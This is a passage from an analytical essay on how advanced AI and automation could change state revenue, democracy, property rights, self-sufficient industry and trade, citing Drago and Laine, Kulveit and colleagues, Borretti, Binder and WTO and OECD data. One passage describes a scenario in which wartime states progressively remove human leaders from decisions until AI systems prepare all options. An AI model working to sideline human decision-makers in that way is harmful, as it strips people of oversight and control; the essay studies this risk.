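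Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers want above all to stay in power, so they buy off the population with welfare when that threat is credible. Drago and Laine accept this account of the Gulf monarchies but are not reassured by it. A ruler who gives way under threat can return to repression when the threat fades, and AI surveillance and armed drones might end the threat permanently. The best example of a generous autocracy therefore depends on citizens having leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to remove.

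### How AI income would differ from oil income

Oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it, so the government that controls the territory can always seize the wells. But an AI company can book its profits abroad and run its models in another country's data centres. This difference matters because oil began to hold back democracy only after governments had captured the profits. If AI companies kept most of their profits, as foreign oil companies did before the 1970s, a government that had also lost its wage taxes would have too little revenue to be a rentier state.

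Even a government that did collect the money might have to listen to the AI companies, if a few of them paid most of the tax and could threaten to leave. They would then be in a strong position to ask for favours, like the merchants in Bates and Lien's model. Public ownership of the companies, or taxes on data centres where they are located, would make AI income more like oil income, and so make the rentier problem more likely.

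Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners, whose ability to pay does not depend on wages in the oil state. AI companies sell to businesses that ultimately depend on consumers, many of whom would have nothing to spend if wages collapsed everywhere. Drago and Laine answer that companies, governments and rich individuals could instead trade land, energy, chips and robots with each other for their own purposes, such as defence or colonising Mars. That is possible in principle, but an economy in which most production no longer serves ordinary consumers is close to full automation. During partial automation, AI companies and the governments that tax them would still benefit from customers having money to spend.

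Most of the oil evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, so of the two countries with the leading AI companies, it is a closer guide to China than to the United States. New revenue that did not depend on the population would probably help a one-party government survive. The United States already has elections, independent courts and a high average income, and researchers have found no consistent harm from oil in countries like that.

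The comparison may also understate the danger in two other respects. Oil income frees a government from taxing its citizens, but they can still farm, trade and find jobs, so they keep some means of their own to organise. AI could take away citizens' earnings while also replacing the revenue the government got from taxing them. Oil states have also always needed human soldiers, police and clerks, so studies of oil cannot show what happens when a government needs neither its citizens' money nor their service.

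### Elections, existing law and goodwill

One objection to this view is that a democracy would keep serving its citizens for as long as it remained a democracy, because people can vote whether or not they pay taxes. Pensioners and the unemployed vote, and politicians seek their support. A government that closed schools because educated workers no longer brought in revenue would have to face the parents at the next election, and courts could enforce people's existing rights.

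Drago and Laine agree that institutions have a lot of inertia, but argue that economic and military incentives outweigh it in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and that industrial societies then needed educated workers, prosperous consumers and freer scientists. They also use an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and it dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. These examples support the claim that technology shapes politics over centuries, but they provide little evidence about how fast a modern constitution would weaken, or whether voters could see the change coming and prevent it.

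Kulveit and colleagues think that elections could continue but have less influence on what governments do. Elected politicians would depend on AI advice that neither they nor their voters could properly check, and oversight bodies would need more AI to review AI's decisions. A government would also lose less by rolling back civil liberties if citizens contributed little to its revenue or security. This is a plausible way for a democracy to decay, although voters, journalists and opposition parties could also use AI to scrutinise the government.

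Regulation might restrain companies, and public opinion might restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections between parts of society can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one part of society can also put more strain on another. If government payments replaced wages, for instance, people's living standards would depend almost entirely on politics, and losing an election could hurt them far more than it does now.

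Leaders may care about their citizens, and would find it easier to be generous if AI made the economy many times larger. Drago and Laine concede that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable even after they had lost their power. But they see no natural limit to greed or to rivalry between states, and note that international tensions have risen at a time of record wealth. They argue that nobody should rely on an arrangement that its beneficiaries cannot enforce.

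That reply is a better argument against depending permanently on goodwill than against generosity itself. Its claim that a generous state would fall behind its rivals assumes that supporting the population takes a significant share of output. If it took 1 per cent, the state would lose very little, and even voters with fairly little power or mildly benevolent leaders might be enough to keep the payments going. If people had to compete with data centres for scarce land and energy, supporting them could cost much more.

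Drago and Laine also consider whether AI could help people and governments cooperate well enough to escape these pressures. They would welcome that, but expect AI to replace workers before the necessary institutions are ready. Because they do not trust institutions to withstand the incentives indefinitely, they want to strengthen democracy and also build technology that keeps people economically useful, so that governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but write that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

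## The view that states will keep their economic role

People who expect states to keep their economic role give two independent reasons. Some accept that machines may do all the work, but point out that the owners have the machines only because a state protects their property rights. Others doubt that AI will change the economy faster than governments can adapt.

### Ownership depends on the state

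Borretti's essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* gives a blunt version of the argument from property. Borretti assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work more cheaply than people, and describes the resulting society as a pyramid. AI systems and robots form the base because they produce everything. The state is at the top because it controls the means of force and enforces property rights. A very thin layer of shareholders sits between them, and machines could do everything these shareholders do, including the work of a chief executive. Old aristocracies supplied the army with officers, but the shareholders would not be needed even for that, since machines could plan wars as well as fight them.

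The shareholders have only a legal claim to the profits, which is worth something only while the state honours it. Borretti imagines a war in which the government wants to take over private planes and factories. When the owners complain and sue, the government arrests them and transfers their shares to itself. The next day, the arms maker Raytheon has generals and members of Congress on its board, and the AI system that runs the company resumes building missiles. Christiano made the same point in reply to the scenario of 10,000 owners. The point also fits the definition of legitimacy that Tilly adopted.

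Governments today have a good reason not to confiscate property. Countries that respect it tend to do better, because people invest and work less if they expect to lose the proceeds. Borretti replies that this holds only while people create the wealth, because an AI system that follows orders would produce just as much for a new owner.

That reply is reasonable for near-full automation, but until then the deterrent to seizing property would remain strong. During partial automation, a government that seized a leading AI company could lose the engineers who improve the company's models and the investors who pay for its next data centre. On Borretti's reasoning, a government would be less free to seize property during the transition than after it.

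A government would rarely need to seize anything to collect tax. Most people pay because the alternatives are to break the law or leave a country where their business is doing well. The owner of an AI company would face the same choice, at least while the tax rate stayed well short of confiscation.

Governments may also want control of AI long before any war. An AGI that could invent weapons faster than people can would alter the balance of power between countries, and security officials watch for such changes even when elected politicians do not. Officials could increase their control without nationalising AI companies. They could begin with informal visits to ask about progress, then require reports, restrict who may use a model, and take direct control if the danger seemed great enough. American law already provides tools for this, including export controls on technology with military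 uses and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give defence orders priority over a company's other business.

Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and the spread of missile technology somewhat, but they failed to contain encryption, which anyone could copy. AI has something in common with both nuclear weapons and encryption, because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, but running it for millions of users takes large, conspicuous data centres. If a government acted late, similar systems might already be running in a dozen other countries.

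### Whose orders the machines would follow

Borretti assumes that the state would never let companies have autonomous weapons, just as it does not let them own nuclear weapons or fighter jets. But states once let chartered trading companies, such as the East India Company, keep their own armies. Even if a government kept all autonomous weapons itself, it could still depend on the company whose software controls them.

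In the Raytheon example, the AI system accepts its new board because it is "aligned", meaning that it does what it is told. But somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows. If the developer holds the passwords, issues the updates and has trained the model to obey the developer, then registering a new shareholder doesn't change whom the system obeys. The government could arrest the staff and demand the passwords, but it would need police, soldiers and investigators who could work without the company's systems for as long as the dispute lasted.

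This is the weakest part of the argument, and Borretti does not examine it. Carvalho warns that AI companies could quietly give their opponents a worse version of a product, and they could do this to ministries and armies as well as to firms. A government would be in the position Borretti assumes if it kept several suppliers, ran the models on its own computers, and retained enough staff to manage without them for a time, but not if it had handed its administration to a single supplier, whatever the law allowed. The US government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 offer some early evidence of how much governments can still compel such companies to do.

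Borretti thinks the main disagreement is over whether the rich already control the state. If they do, no government will expropriate them. Borretti argues that the rich have less political power than people suppose and that a population that had lost its jobs would not defend them, but offers little evidence for either claim. In Carvalho's account of the AI complex, the companies and the security agencies have become partners, so the officials best placed to seize the companies would be reluctant to do it.

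A state can also seize only the AI infrastructure it can reach. The United States and China have leading AI companies within their borders. A smaller country whose firms and ministries use models that run abroad cannot occupy the data centres that run them, and its threats would be less effective. The argument from force is therefore stronger for a few powerful states than for all states.

Borretti does not find this reassuring. In the essay, the state defeats the owners, but its human leaders then lose control too. People are slow, need sleep and know a fraction of what the machines know, so a government at war would gain by taking them out of its decisions. States that did this would defeat states that did not, until presidents and generals only chose from lists of options that AI systems had prepared. Such a state could still tax production, buy weapons and pay welfare to the unemployed.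 It would have kept its economic role without needing its citizens, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The argument from force is therefore a reply to the claim that owners could do without the state, but it does not address the concern that the state could do without its population.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, based on how earlier technologies spread. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and persuading people and firms to adopt those products. Each step has its own limits on speed, so a better model does not raise output immediately. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing part of human work to be supervising AI. They describe this as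 the median outcome and do not try to predict what would come after it.

If this view is right, the economy will remain only partly automated for a long time. The people who supervise AI systems will earn wages, their employers will withhold tax from them, and legislatures will have many years to find other sources of revenue.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on how much AI could change society. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials continue to take years because of regulation and the risk to patients.

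Kapoor and colleagues want to address these bottlenecks. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they ask whether regulators could make drug testing itself faster. Reforms that bring the benefits of AI sooner could also bring forward its effects on jobs and wages, which complicates the case for expecting states to have plenty of time. Governments would then have to reform their tax systems alongside their hospitals and regulators.

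Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked results and what it can do on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. Much of what managers, nurses and civil servants do is also hard to check, so a lasting gap would slow automation well beyond research. However, Kapoor and colleagues tested the systems of 2026, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

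Firms have adopted AI much faster in software than in most other work, partly because they can test the product at once and need no new machinery. A government could run into fiscal trouble before the slower industries changed, because income taxes fall most heavily on well-paid workers, many of whom work at a computer.

Governments are organisations too, and often slow to change. If firms could rebuild their operations around AI in two or three years while a tax reform took ten, slow organisational change in government would hurt the state. The argument about pace therefore holds only if legislatures and tax offices adapt at least as quickly as the firms they tax.

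### Growth and the tax base

AI could also strengthen states by making economies larger. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes a "virtuous cycle" that begins when AI lowers the cost of producing things and makes them more valuable to consumers. People then buy and sell more. With tax rates unchanged, governments collect more from the larger incomes, profits and sales. They can spend the money on roads, schools, research and courts, which make private firms more productive.

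Even if tax rates stay the same, revenue can grow more slowly than output when income shifts from wages to capital, because governments usually tax wages more heavily. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits and other capital income at 15 per cent. If wages make up 60 of every 100 units of output and capital income the other 40, revenue is 24. If AI doubles output and wages fall to a fifth of it, revenue rises by half to 36 but drops from 24 to 18 per cent of output. If wages disappeared, output would have to grow by 60 per cent, to 160, to keep revenue at 24.

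These rates are invented, but they show what the growth argument requires. A government could become richer while controlling a smaller share of the economy. Whether it could still do its job would depend on what public services cost by then and how much more its wealthiest taxpayers could spend on influencing it.

How much public spending adds to private growth also depends on whether people or AI do the work. An AI company benefits from a reliable electricity grid and honest courts however few people it employs. It benefits from schools only if it needs educated people, which is why Drago and Laine expect governments to neglect schools. Zeytoon-Nejad expects human judgement, creativity and leadership to remain valuable, so the virtuous cycle describes an economy that is only partly automated. In such an economy, the cycle is a plausible account of how AI could help pay for the state.

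### Forecasts from the 1990s

Predictions of the state's decline were common in the 1990s, when trade barriers were falling and the internet was new. In 1995 the business strategist Kenichi Ohmae published *The End of the Nation State*, which called the nation state "an unnatural, even dysfunctional, unit" for organising economic activity. Kirkus Reviews, which quoted this description, found the book persuasive. According to Publishers Weekly, Ohmae expected nation states to give way to autonomous "region states", economic zones with their own ties to the world market. In 1997, Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that governments would lose more than half their capacity to tax.

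The political economist Susan Strange wrote in *The declining authority of states*, a chapter of her 1996 book, that heads of government might be the last to recognise that they had lost their old authority over societies and economies. She gave three reasons, which she restated in *The Erosion of the State*: war-making and security had become less important, governments could not control the value of their currencies, and they were losing credibility as providers of welfare.

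Tax revenue has not followed Ohmae's forecast. According to the OECD, its members' average rose from 24.9 per cent of GDP in 1965 to 32.9 per cent in 2000. It dipped around the financial crisis, then recovered to a record 34.1 per cent in 2024, the latest figure in the OECD's *Tax revenue context* of September 2026.

| OECD average, % of GDP | 1965 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
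| All taxes | 24.9 | 30.8 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| Social security contributions | 4.5 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Personal income tax | 6.8 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Taxes on goods and services | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Property taxes | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The average includes some large falls. Between 2000 and the latest year available, tax revenue rose as a share of GDP in 27 of the 38 members and fell in 11. It fell from 50.0 to 41.4 per cent in Sweden and from 28.3 to 25.6 per cent in the United States. Ireland had a larger fall, from 30.8 to 21.7 per cent, but much of it reflects an exceptional jump in measured GDP in 2015. All of these falls are much smaller than Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected.

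The figures are a weaker test of Strange's claim. She expected the state to become one source of authority among several, not to disappear. She also argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that governments' growing intervention in citizens' lives had partly hidden their loss of power. A government can collect a record amount of tax and still have less influence over investment, prices and jobs than it once had. The same caution applies to AI, since revenue might not fall even in a state captured by its largest companies.

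### Why globalisation did not shrink the state

Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found that countries more exposed to international trade had larger governments. The pattern held for most measures of public spending, in both rich and poor countries, and after a wide range of statistical controls. Rodrik's explanation was that trade exposes people to shocks from abroad, and government spending acts as insurance by reducing that risk. He supported this by showing that the relationship was strongest in countries whose export prices moved most unpredictably relative to their import prices.

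Later research has made the insurance explanation less certain. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) proposes that openness goes with larger government only in democracies whose export prices are volatile, since voters there face risks and can demand protection from them. Bergh (2020), in *The Compensation Hypothesis Revisited and Reversed*, points out that open economies are on average no more volatile than closed ones, and that openness does not clearly lead voters to want more social security. More than 1,100 published estimates of globalisation's effect on public spending average roughly zero after allowing for journals' preference for significant results, though they suggest mild downward pressure on social spending. Globalisation evidently did not shrink the state, but there is only weak evidence that it enlarged it.

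If Rodrik's explanation is even partly right, automation might increase demand for government too, because people who feared for their jobs would want protection. Voting could get them that protection only while elections still determined what governments did, and governments would need the money to provide it.

How governments raised revenue under globalisation matters for AI. In *The impact of globalisation on tax structures in OECD countries*, Egger, Nigai and Strecker (2016) calculated the tax on workers' pay at every level of earnings in 65 large economies between 1980 and 2007. They used differences in the costs of trade and migration to isolate the effect of openness. Until 1993, greater openness led OECD governments to raise taxes most on high earners. After that, high earners could move abroad more easily, and the pattern reversed. Between 1994 and 2007, openness raised the tax rate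 on middle-class pay by about 1.5 percentage points in the average OECD country and lowered the rate for the top 1 per cent of earners. The journal version of the study, *The Taxing Deed of Globalization* (2019), puts the cut for top earners at between 0.59 and 1.45 points. Egger and colleagues found no such effect outside the OECD.

Governments kept their revenue partly by taxing people who could not easily leave. Taxes on wages also account for much of the long-term rise in taxes. Social security contributions made up nearly half of the increase in the OECD average between 1965 and 2023, and personal income tax about a sixth, although the average now covers more countries than it did in 1965.

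The forecasters of the 1990s underestimated how readily governments would shift taxes from people who could leave to people who could not, and anyone who predicts that AI will end the state could make a similar mistake. But globalisation left most people in work, whereas AI that replaced labour would remove the tax base that governments fell back on. So that period is not evidence of what governments would do if most people had no wages to tax. During partial automation, governments could raise taxes further on people who still had jobs, but that would give employers another reason to replace them.

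Corporate income tax gives this view some support, because it falls on profits, which would grow as wages shrank. Revenue from the tax rose from 2.1 to 3.8 per cent of GDP between 1965 and 2023, even though most OECD governments cut their rates substantially after the mid-1980s. But it would have to raise roughly five times as much as it does now to replace both social security contributions and the income tax on employees' pay.

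## Whether a private group could supply itself, and what that would do to trade

Carvalho's car-factory family can stop buying and selling only if its robots make everything the family uses, including more robots. No company comes close to that today, as AI companies and robot makers rely on suppliers in many countries. To supply itself, a private group would have to replace all of those suppliers, and it might still be better off buying from them.

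### What an automated producer needs

Chips would be the hardest supply to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. It prints them with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML buys the mirrors for those machines from Zeiss in Germany. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make almost all the high-speed memory that AI chips need. A group that built its own chip factory would still have to buy the machines inside it, or learn to make both the machines and the tools used to build them.

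Minerals are plentiful, but a few places supply much of the output. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts on automated industry, Indonesia produces about 60 per cent of the world's nickel, and platinum-group metals come mainly from three deposits. Dysprosium, a rare earth that keeps motor magnets working at high temperatures, comes mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Dysprosium is only 2 to 4 per cent of these magnets, but magnets without any rare earths store about a tenth as much energy. Copper is easier to replace, because an aluminium cable with 1.6 times the cross-section carries the same current at half the weight. To supply itself with every mineral, a private group would need mines on several continents, each subject to some government's laws. Otherwise, it would have to accept worse machines.

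Energy would be less of an obstacle for a small group. The same series assumes that a robot draws about 1 kilowatt and a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts. At those rates, 10,000 robots and 1,000 servers would need about 22 megawatts, the output of a small power station. The group could generate that much with solar panels and batteries if it could make or buy them. It would also need land for the panels, mines, factories and farms, and most of the useful land already has an owner.

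Machines also wear out. Structures in American industry lose 2 to 4 per cent of their value a year, and equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent. At 15 per cent a year, equipment loses half its value in a little over four years, though part of that loss is obsolescence and the machines themselves may last longer. A group with a large store of chips and spare parts could therefore do without outside trade for several years, even if it were not self-sufficient. That might be long enough to outlast a dispute with a government, provided the group could also guard its sites, which would take more machines that need chips and spare parts.

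### A loop of steel and robots

*Ascended Economy?*, a Slate Star Codex blog essay about companies that run themselves, describes one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses those robots to produce steel. They sell to each other and can keep growing without any other customer. The essay gives no quantities, but invented numbers show when such a loop can sustain itself.

Suppose that building a robot uses up 2 tonnes of steel, and that producing a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 robots, because robots wear out in the mines and mills. Making the steel for a new robot then uses up 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 robots. Each robot built leaves a surplus of 0.6, which the owners can use to make more steel or for something else, such as housework. If a robot took 6 tonnes of steel, building each one would use up 1.2 robots, and the number of robots would soon dwindle.

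A loop with thousands of goods must likewise use up less than one unit of each good, counting all the indirect inputs, to make another unit of that good.

Now suppose that every robot also needs a chip that only outsiders make. A group with 1,000 chips can build at most 1,000 robots, however much steel it has, before it must buy more chips. If a chip costs *p* tonnes of steel, a robot in effect costs 2 + *p* tonnes, and the loop can grow only if (2 + *p*) × 0.2 is less than 1, so *p* must be below 3. At a price of 1 tonne, the 5 tonnes a robot produces pay for about 1.7 new robots. At 3 tonnes, they pay for exactly one, and the chip maker takes the whole surplus.

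A group could therefore make nearly everything it needed and still have to accept one supplier's terms for the rest, if that supplier had no rivals. This is the hold-up problem that Carvalho described, except that here the AI owner is the customer who cannot switch.

### How fast automated industry could grow

A real economy has a great many of these links, and governments record them in input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used the American tables for 2017 to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. He argues that today's economy consumes about four fifths of its output partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them. If robots could run the factories, owners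 could reinvest much more.

The calculation is simplest for an imaginary economy with one product. Let *a* be the share of output used up as materials, *d* the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *b* the amount of equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. If the economy reinvests the rest of its output, it grows at the rate (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*. With *a* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.7, the growth rate is 0.57 a year, and output doubles in about 15 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes the same calculation for 398 industries at once, with tables in place of the three numbers, and looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest. The results below assume that factories run around the clock, except for maintenance. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

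| Condition added | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Work costs nothing | 0.8 |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 |
| Factories and equipment take time to complete | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 |

Binder's essay and the series use the same method and nearly the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, also suggests rapid doubling, and the series describes its result as in line with theirs. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses much faster growth, with doubling times as short as a week. It describes a first phase in which AI directs human workers, a second in which machines copy themselves, and a third in which factories build things with atomic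 precision.

Estimates of how quickly a robot pays for itself are more dramatic but less informative. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could earn back its cost in six weeks if it worked day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates less than six months for a robot priced at about $100,000. Both figures depend on today's wages, which would fall as robots competed for the work. They also leave out most of what a robot needs to make another robot, such as steel mills, power stations and machine tools. In the fastest-growing economy that the series describes, construction and machinery together make up more than a third of output, and robot manufacturing only 1.4 per cent.

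Most economists expect far slower growth. Binder cites a well-known estimate that AI will add about 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade, and objects that it in effect depends on AI staying at its 2023 level. That disagreement is mainly about whether full automation will happen. Critics who accept full automation as a premise argue that cheap labour would drive up the price of everything that must be combined with it, above all land, minerals and energy.

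The input-output results answer part of that objection. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so more expensive metals make little difference. Fuel matters more, since by the series' estimate, building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the world's oil. A switch to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to roughly a year and a half, before allowing for construction delays or consumption. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years, and the prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors compete for machinery and builders. Land is harder to assess with these methods, because the tables record what industries buy from each other but not whether anyone will sell them a site.

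### How small a complete set of industries could be

These calculations describe a whole economy doubling. The series leaves out foreign trade, which amounts to assuming that American industry could make the parts it now imports at about the same cost. That assumption is reasonable for estimating the growth of the world economy, but it doesn't show whether one company, or even one country, could produce all its own inputs.

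*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, an online essay by a manufacturing engineer, argues that part of an economy could separate from the rest. Its author imagines automated mines, smelters and machine shops that make mostly machinery for each other. This core would not need doctors, day care or most of today's manufacturing, since factories now mainly make consumer goods. It would still trade for whatever it could not make, and the essay gives semiconductors and rare earths as examples.

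A reader replied that nearly every industry is within a few steps of steel, concrete and copper wire, so a separate core in the Australian outback would have to make almost all staple goods as cheaply as the rest of the world does. The reader said it would by then be about the size of a large country's economy. The author answered that the core would be very big but much smaller than the current economy. Neither had an estimate of the minimum size, which would settle whether a private group could supply itself.

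Jobs that machines cannot yet do are another limit. Binder says people still have to fit the wiring in electric vehicles because robots handle flexible parts badly, and manufacturers get round this by designing products with rigid conductors. He calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is a strong argument against the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would stop growth. But a group that wants to live apart would have to hire outsiders even for one task in 20, and those workers could bargain or leave.

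A private group therefore looks unlikely to supply itself completely in the early years of advanced AI, even if automation went very far. A large country, or a few friendly countries, could do it much sooner. A very large company might produce most of what it needs while still buying chips and some minerals. A compact factory that could copy itself from common local materials would change this judgement, because a family could then own a complete economy. But such a factory would require technology well beyond the production methods in Binder's calculation.

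The attempt would also be hard to hide because of its size. A group building its own mines, chip factories and power stations would spend years acquiring land, importing equipment and applying for permits, and governments could set conditions at each stage.

### Why a self-sufficient group might still trade

A group that could make everything itself might still prefer to buy some things from outsiders. Suppose one of its automated plants can make either 10 chips or 10 units of food a year, so the group gives up 1 chip for each unit of food it makes. An outside farmer can grow 1 unit of food a year or, with the same effort, make 0.2 chips. The plant is ten times as productive as the farmer in food and fifty times as productive in chips, but food is still cheaper outside because the farmer gives up only 0.2 chips to grow a unit.

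If a unit of food trades for 0.5 chips, both sides gain. The group gets its food for 0.5 chips instead of 1, and the farmer receives 0.5 chips instead of making 0.2. Any rate between 0.2 and 1 would leave both better off. Economists call this comparative advantage. It depends on what each side gives up to produce something, even if one side is better at producing everything.

The combined gain in this example is 0.8 chips for each unit of food, minus the costs of trading. If transport, inspection, insurance and the risk of sabotage cost more than 0.8, the group will grow its own food. If they cost 0.3, a government could charge a tariff of up to 0.5 before the trade stopped. The government can collect a tariff from the group only if buying from outsiders still saves the group money.

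The saving would also matter less as the group grew. If trade with outsiders supplied a tenth of the group's income, and its output then doubled every year while that trade stayed the same size, trade's share would fall to about one ten-thousandth after ten years. An embargo would then do the group little harm. Owners with different minerals or machines could also trade with each other, which would leave outsiders with less to offer.

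Competition for land and energy is a more serious problem. Suppose the farmer rents a field whose yearly crop sells for 0.5 chips. If the group could cover the field with solar panels and produce power worth 5 chips a year, it could pay ten times the crop's value in rent. The landowner would earn more, but the farmer would lose the field. If this happened to enough fields, food would become scarce and expensive for everyone without land or shares to live on.

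Comparative advantage guarantees that people gain by trading what they have rather than keeping it, but not that what they have will be worth enough to live on. Binder recalls that horses worked in fields and carried cavalry until engines made them surplus. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and stabling it. Unlike horses, many people own land or other property and can vote for taxes on those who own more. The gains from trade protect them only as long as somebody enforces those rights, since a group that could take their land would not need to rent it.

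### Whether automated production needs human customers

Many people expect that owners will still need the public as customers. They argue that machines don't buy goods for themselves, so if most people lost their wages, nobody would buy what the machines made. On this view, owners would have to accept a public income funded by taxes to keep their businesses going.

Production needs people who want the output, at least while AI systems act only as tools, but those people need not be the general public. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers used to receive 60 and owners 40. If machines replace the workers, the owners receive all 100. They can spend the extra 60 on mansions, private medical research and rockets, or invest it in more machines. Factories would make fewer family cars and more of whatever the owners wanted, and total spending need not fall.

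Companies also would not gain by giving people money to buy their products. A firm that contributed $1 million to a public income would get only part of it back in sales, since people would spend most of the money elsewhere. The firm would also have to supply the goods it sold. Even if all companies contributed, they would at best get their money back and would have given away the goods.

Slate Star Codex makes a better case for human customers. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones could sell to existing companies, so every chain of suppliers should eventually end with a person who wants a product. On this view, loops like the one between steel and robots would form only by accident, because a rich person could pay for one but would have no reason to. But owners who want independence, military strength or a lead over a rival would have a reason, since a growing stock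 of machines could provide any of these. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output for competitive reasons. He estimates that even an economy that reinvested only half would double every 20 months.

Ordinary customers still matter during the transition. A factory that makes family cars cannot switch to making rockets in a month. If wages fell quickly, shops and manufacturers would lose sales well before owners' spending replaced them, causing a recession. So while automation was partial, many firms would have reason to support policies that kept household incomes up. That reason would weaken as more of the economy produced for owners, governments and other machines.

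### AI and trade between countries

The World Trade Organization (WTO) projected in its *World Trade Report 2025* that AI could raise global trade by 34 to 37 per cent and global GDP by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040, according to Reuters' *AI set to transform global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (2025). The increases would come from higher productivity and lower trading costs. The WTO also warned that AI could widen economic divides without suitable policies. Four WTO economists call the projected rise in trade the "40 by 40" effect in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025).

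These projections of a 12 or 13 per cent gain by 2040 are for partial automation. They are little guide to trade under near-full automation, with an economy that doubles every year or two. Lower wages abroad are one of the main reasons for importing goods, and that reason would largely disappear. A rich country could make its own clothes and phones with robots, and countries that had hoped to grow by exporting such goods would lose the opportunity. Binder argues that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once they no longer need workers for it. Trade would then depend more on minerals, energy, specialised machines and AI services.

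If an industrial loop stayed inside one country, customs officers would have nothing to inspect or tax, although the government could still tax and regulate it in other ways. If the loop relied on imported chips, they would pass through customs regularly, and the countries that made them could refuse to sell them. In either case, tariffs would not replace taxes on wages, since US customs duties make up less than 6 per cent of federal revenue even after their recent rise.

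Imported AI services are harder to tax than imported goods because they don't pass through customs. If a firm in Kenya replaced its accountants with an AI system running in Virginia, Kenya would lose the income tax on their wages and have no shipment at the border to tax instead.

### The lapsed ban on digital customs duties

For most of the past 28 years, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as films and software sent over the internet. They first made this promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, in May 1998 and renewed it roughly every two years at their ministerial conferences. It was a political commitment that members could not enforce through the WTO's dispute procedure (Jose, 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). It covered only customs duties, so governments could still charge ordinary sales taxes on digital services.

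Renewal became contentious as digital trade grew. Several developing countries feared they were giving up tariff revenue and the freedom to protect their own digital industries. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block the extension, and members agreed only in the last days of the conference. In 2024 they set a final date of 31 March 2026, or the next conference if that came earlier.

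That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and failed to agree on an extension. The United States wanted nearly five years, to give businesses more certainty, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two. According to the American account in USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had accepted an extension to the end of 2030 and the other two blocked it. The moratorium expired on 30 March. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) calls this the first expiry since 1998, but Jose records two earlier lapses, after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003. Members restored the moratorium both times. Those conferences had collapsed over other matters, whereas in 2026 members disagreed about the moratorium itself.

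Members had never settled what the promise covered. On a broad reading, it applied to the content of a transmission, so a country could not charge duty on the value of a downloaded film. Indonesia reads it as covering only the medium that carries the film, and has created a tariff category for some digital goods, though no member has charged such a duty. The broad reading would probably cover an AI service sold from abroad, which might be worth far more than the films and software that members had in mind in 1998.

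Many governments have since made the same promise in smaller groups. In March 2026, 67 members announced interim arrangements to implement an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which bans these duties among its parties and uses the broad reading. A group of 23 members, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, promised not to charge each other such duties from 8 May. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned the Agreement's standing within the WTO in July, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements.

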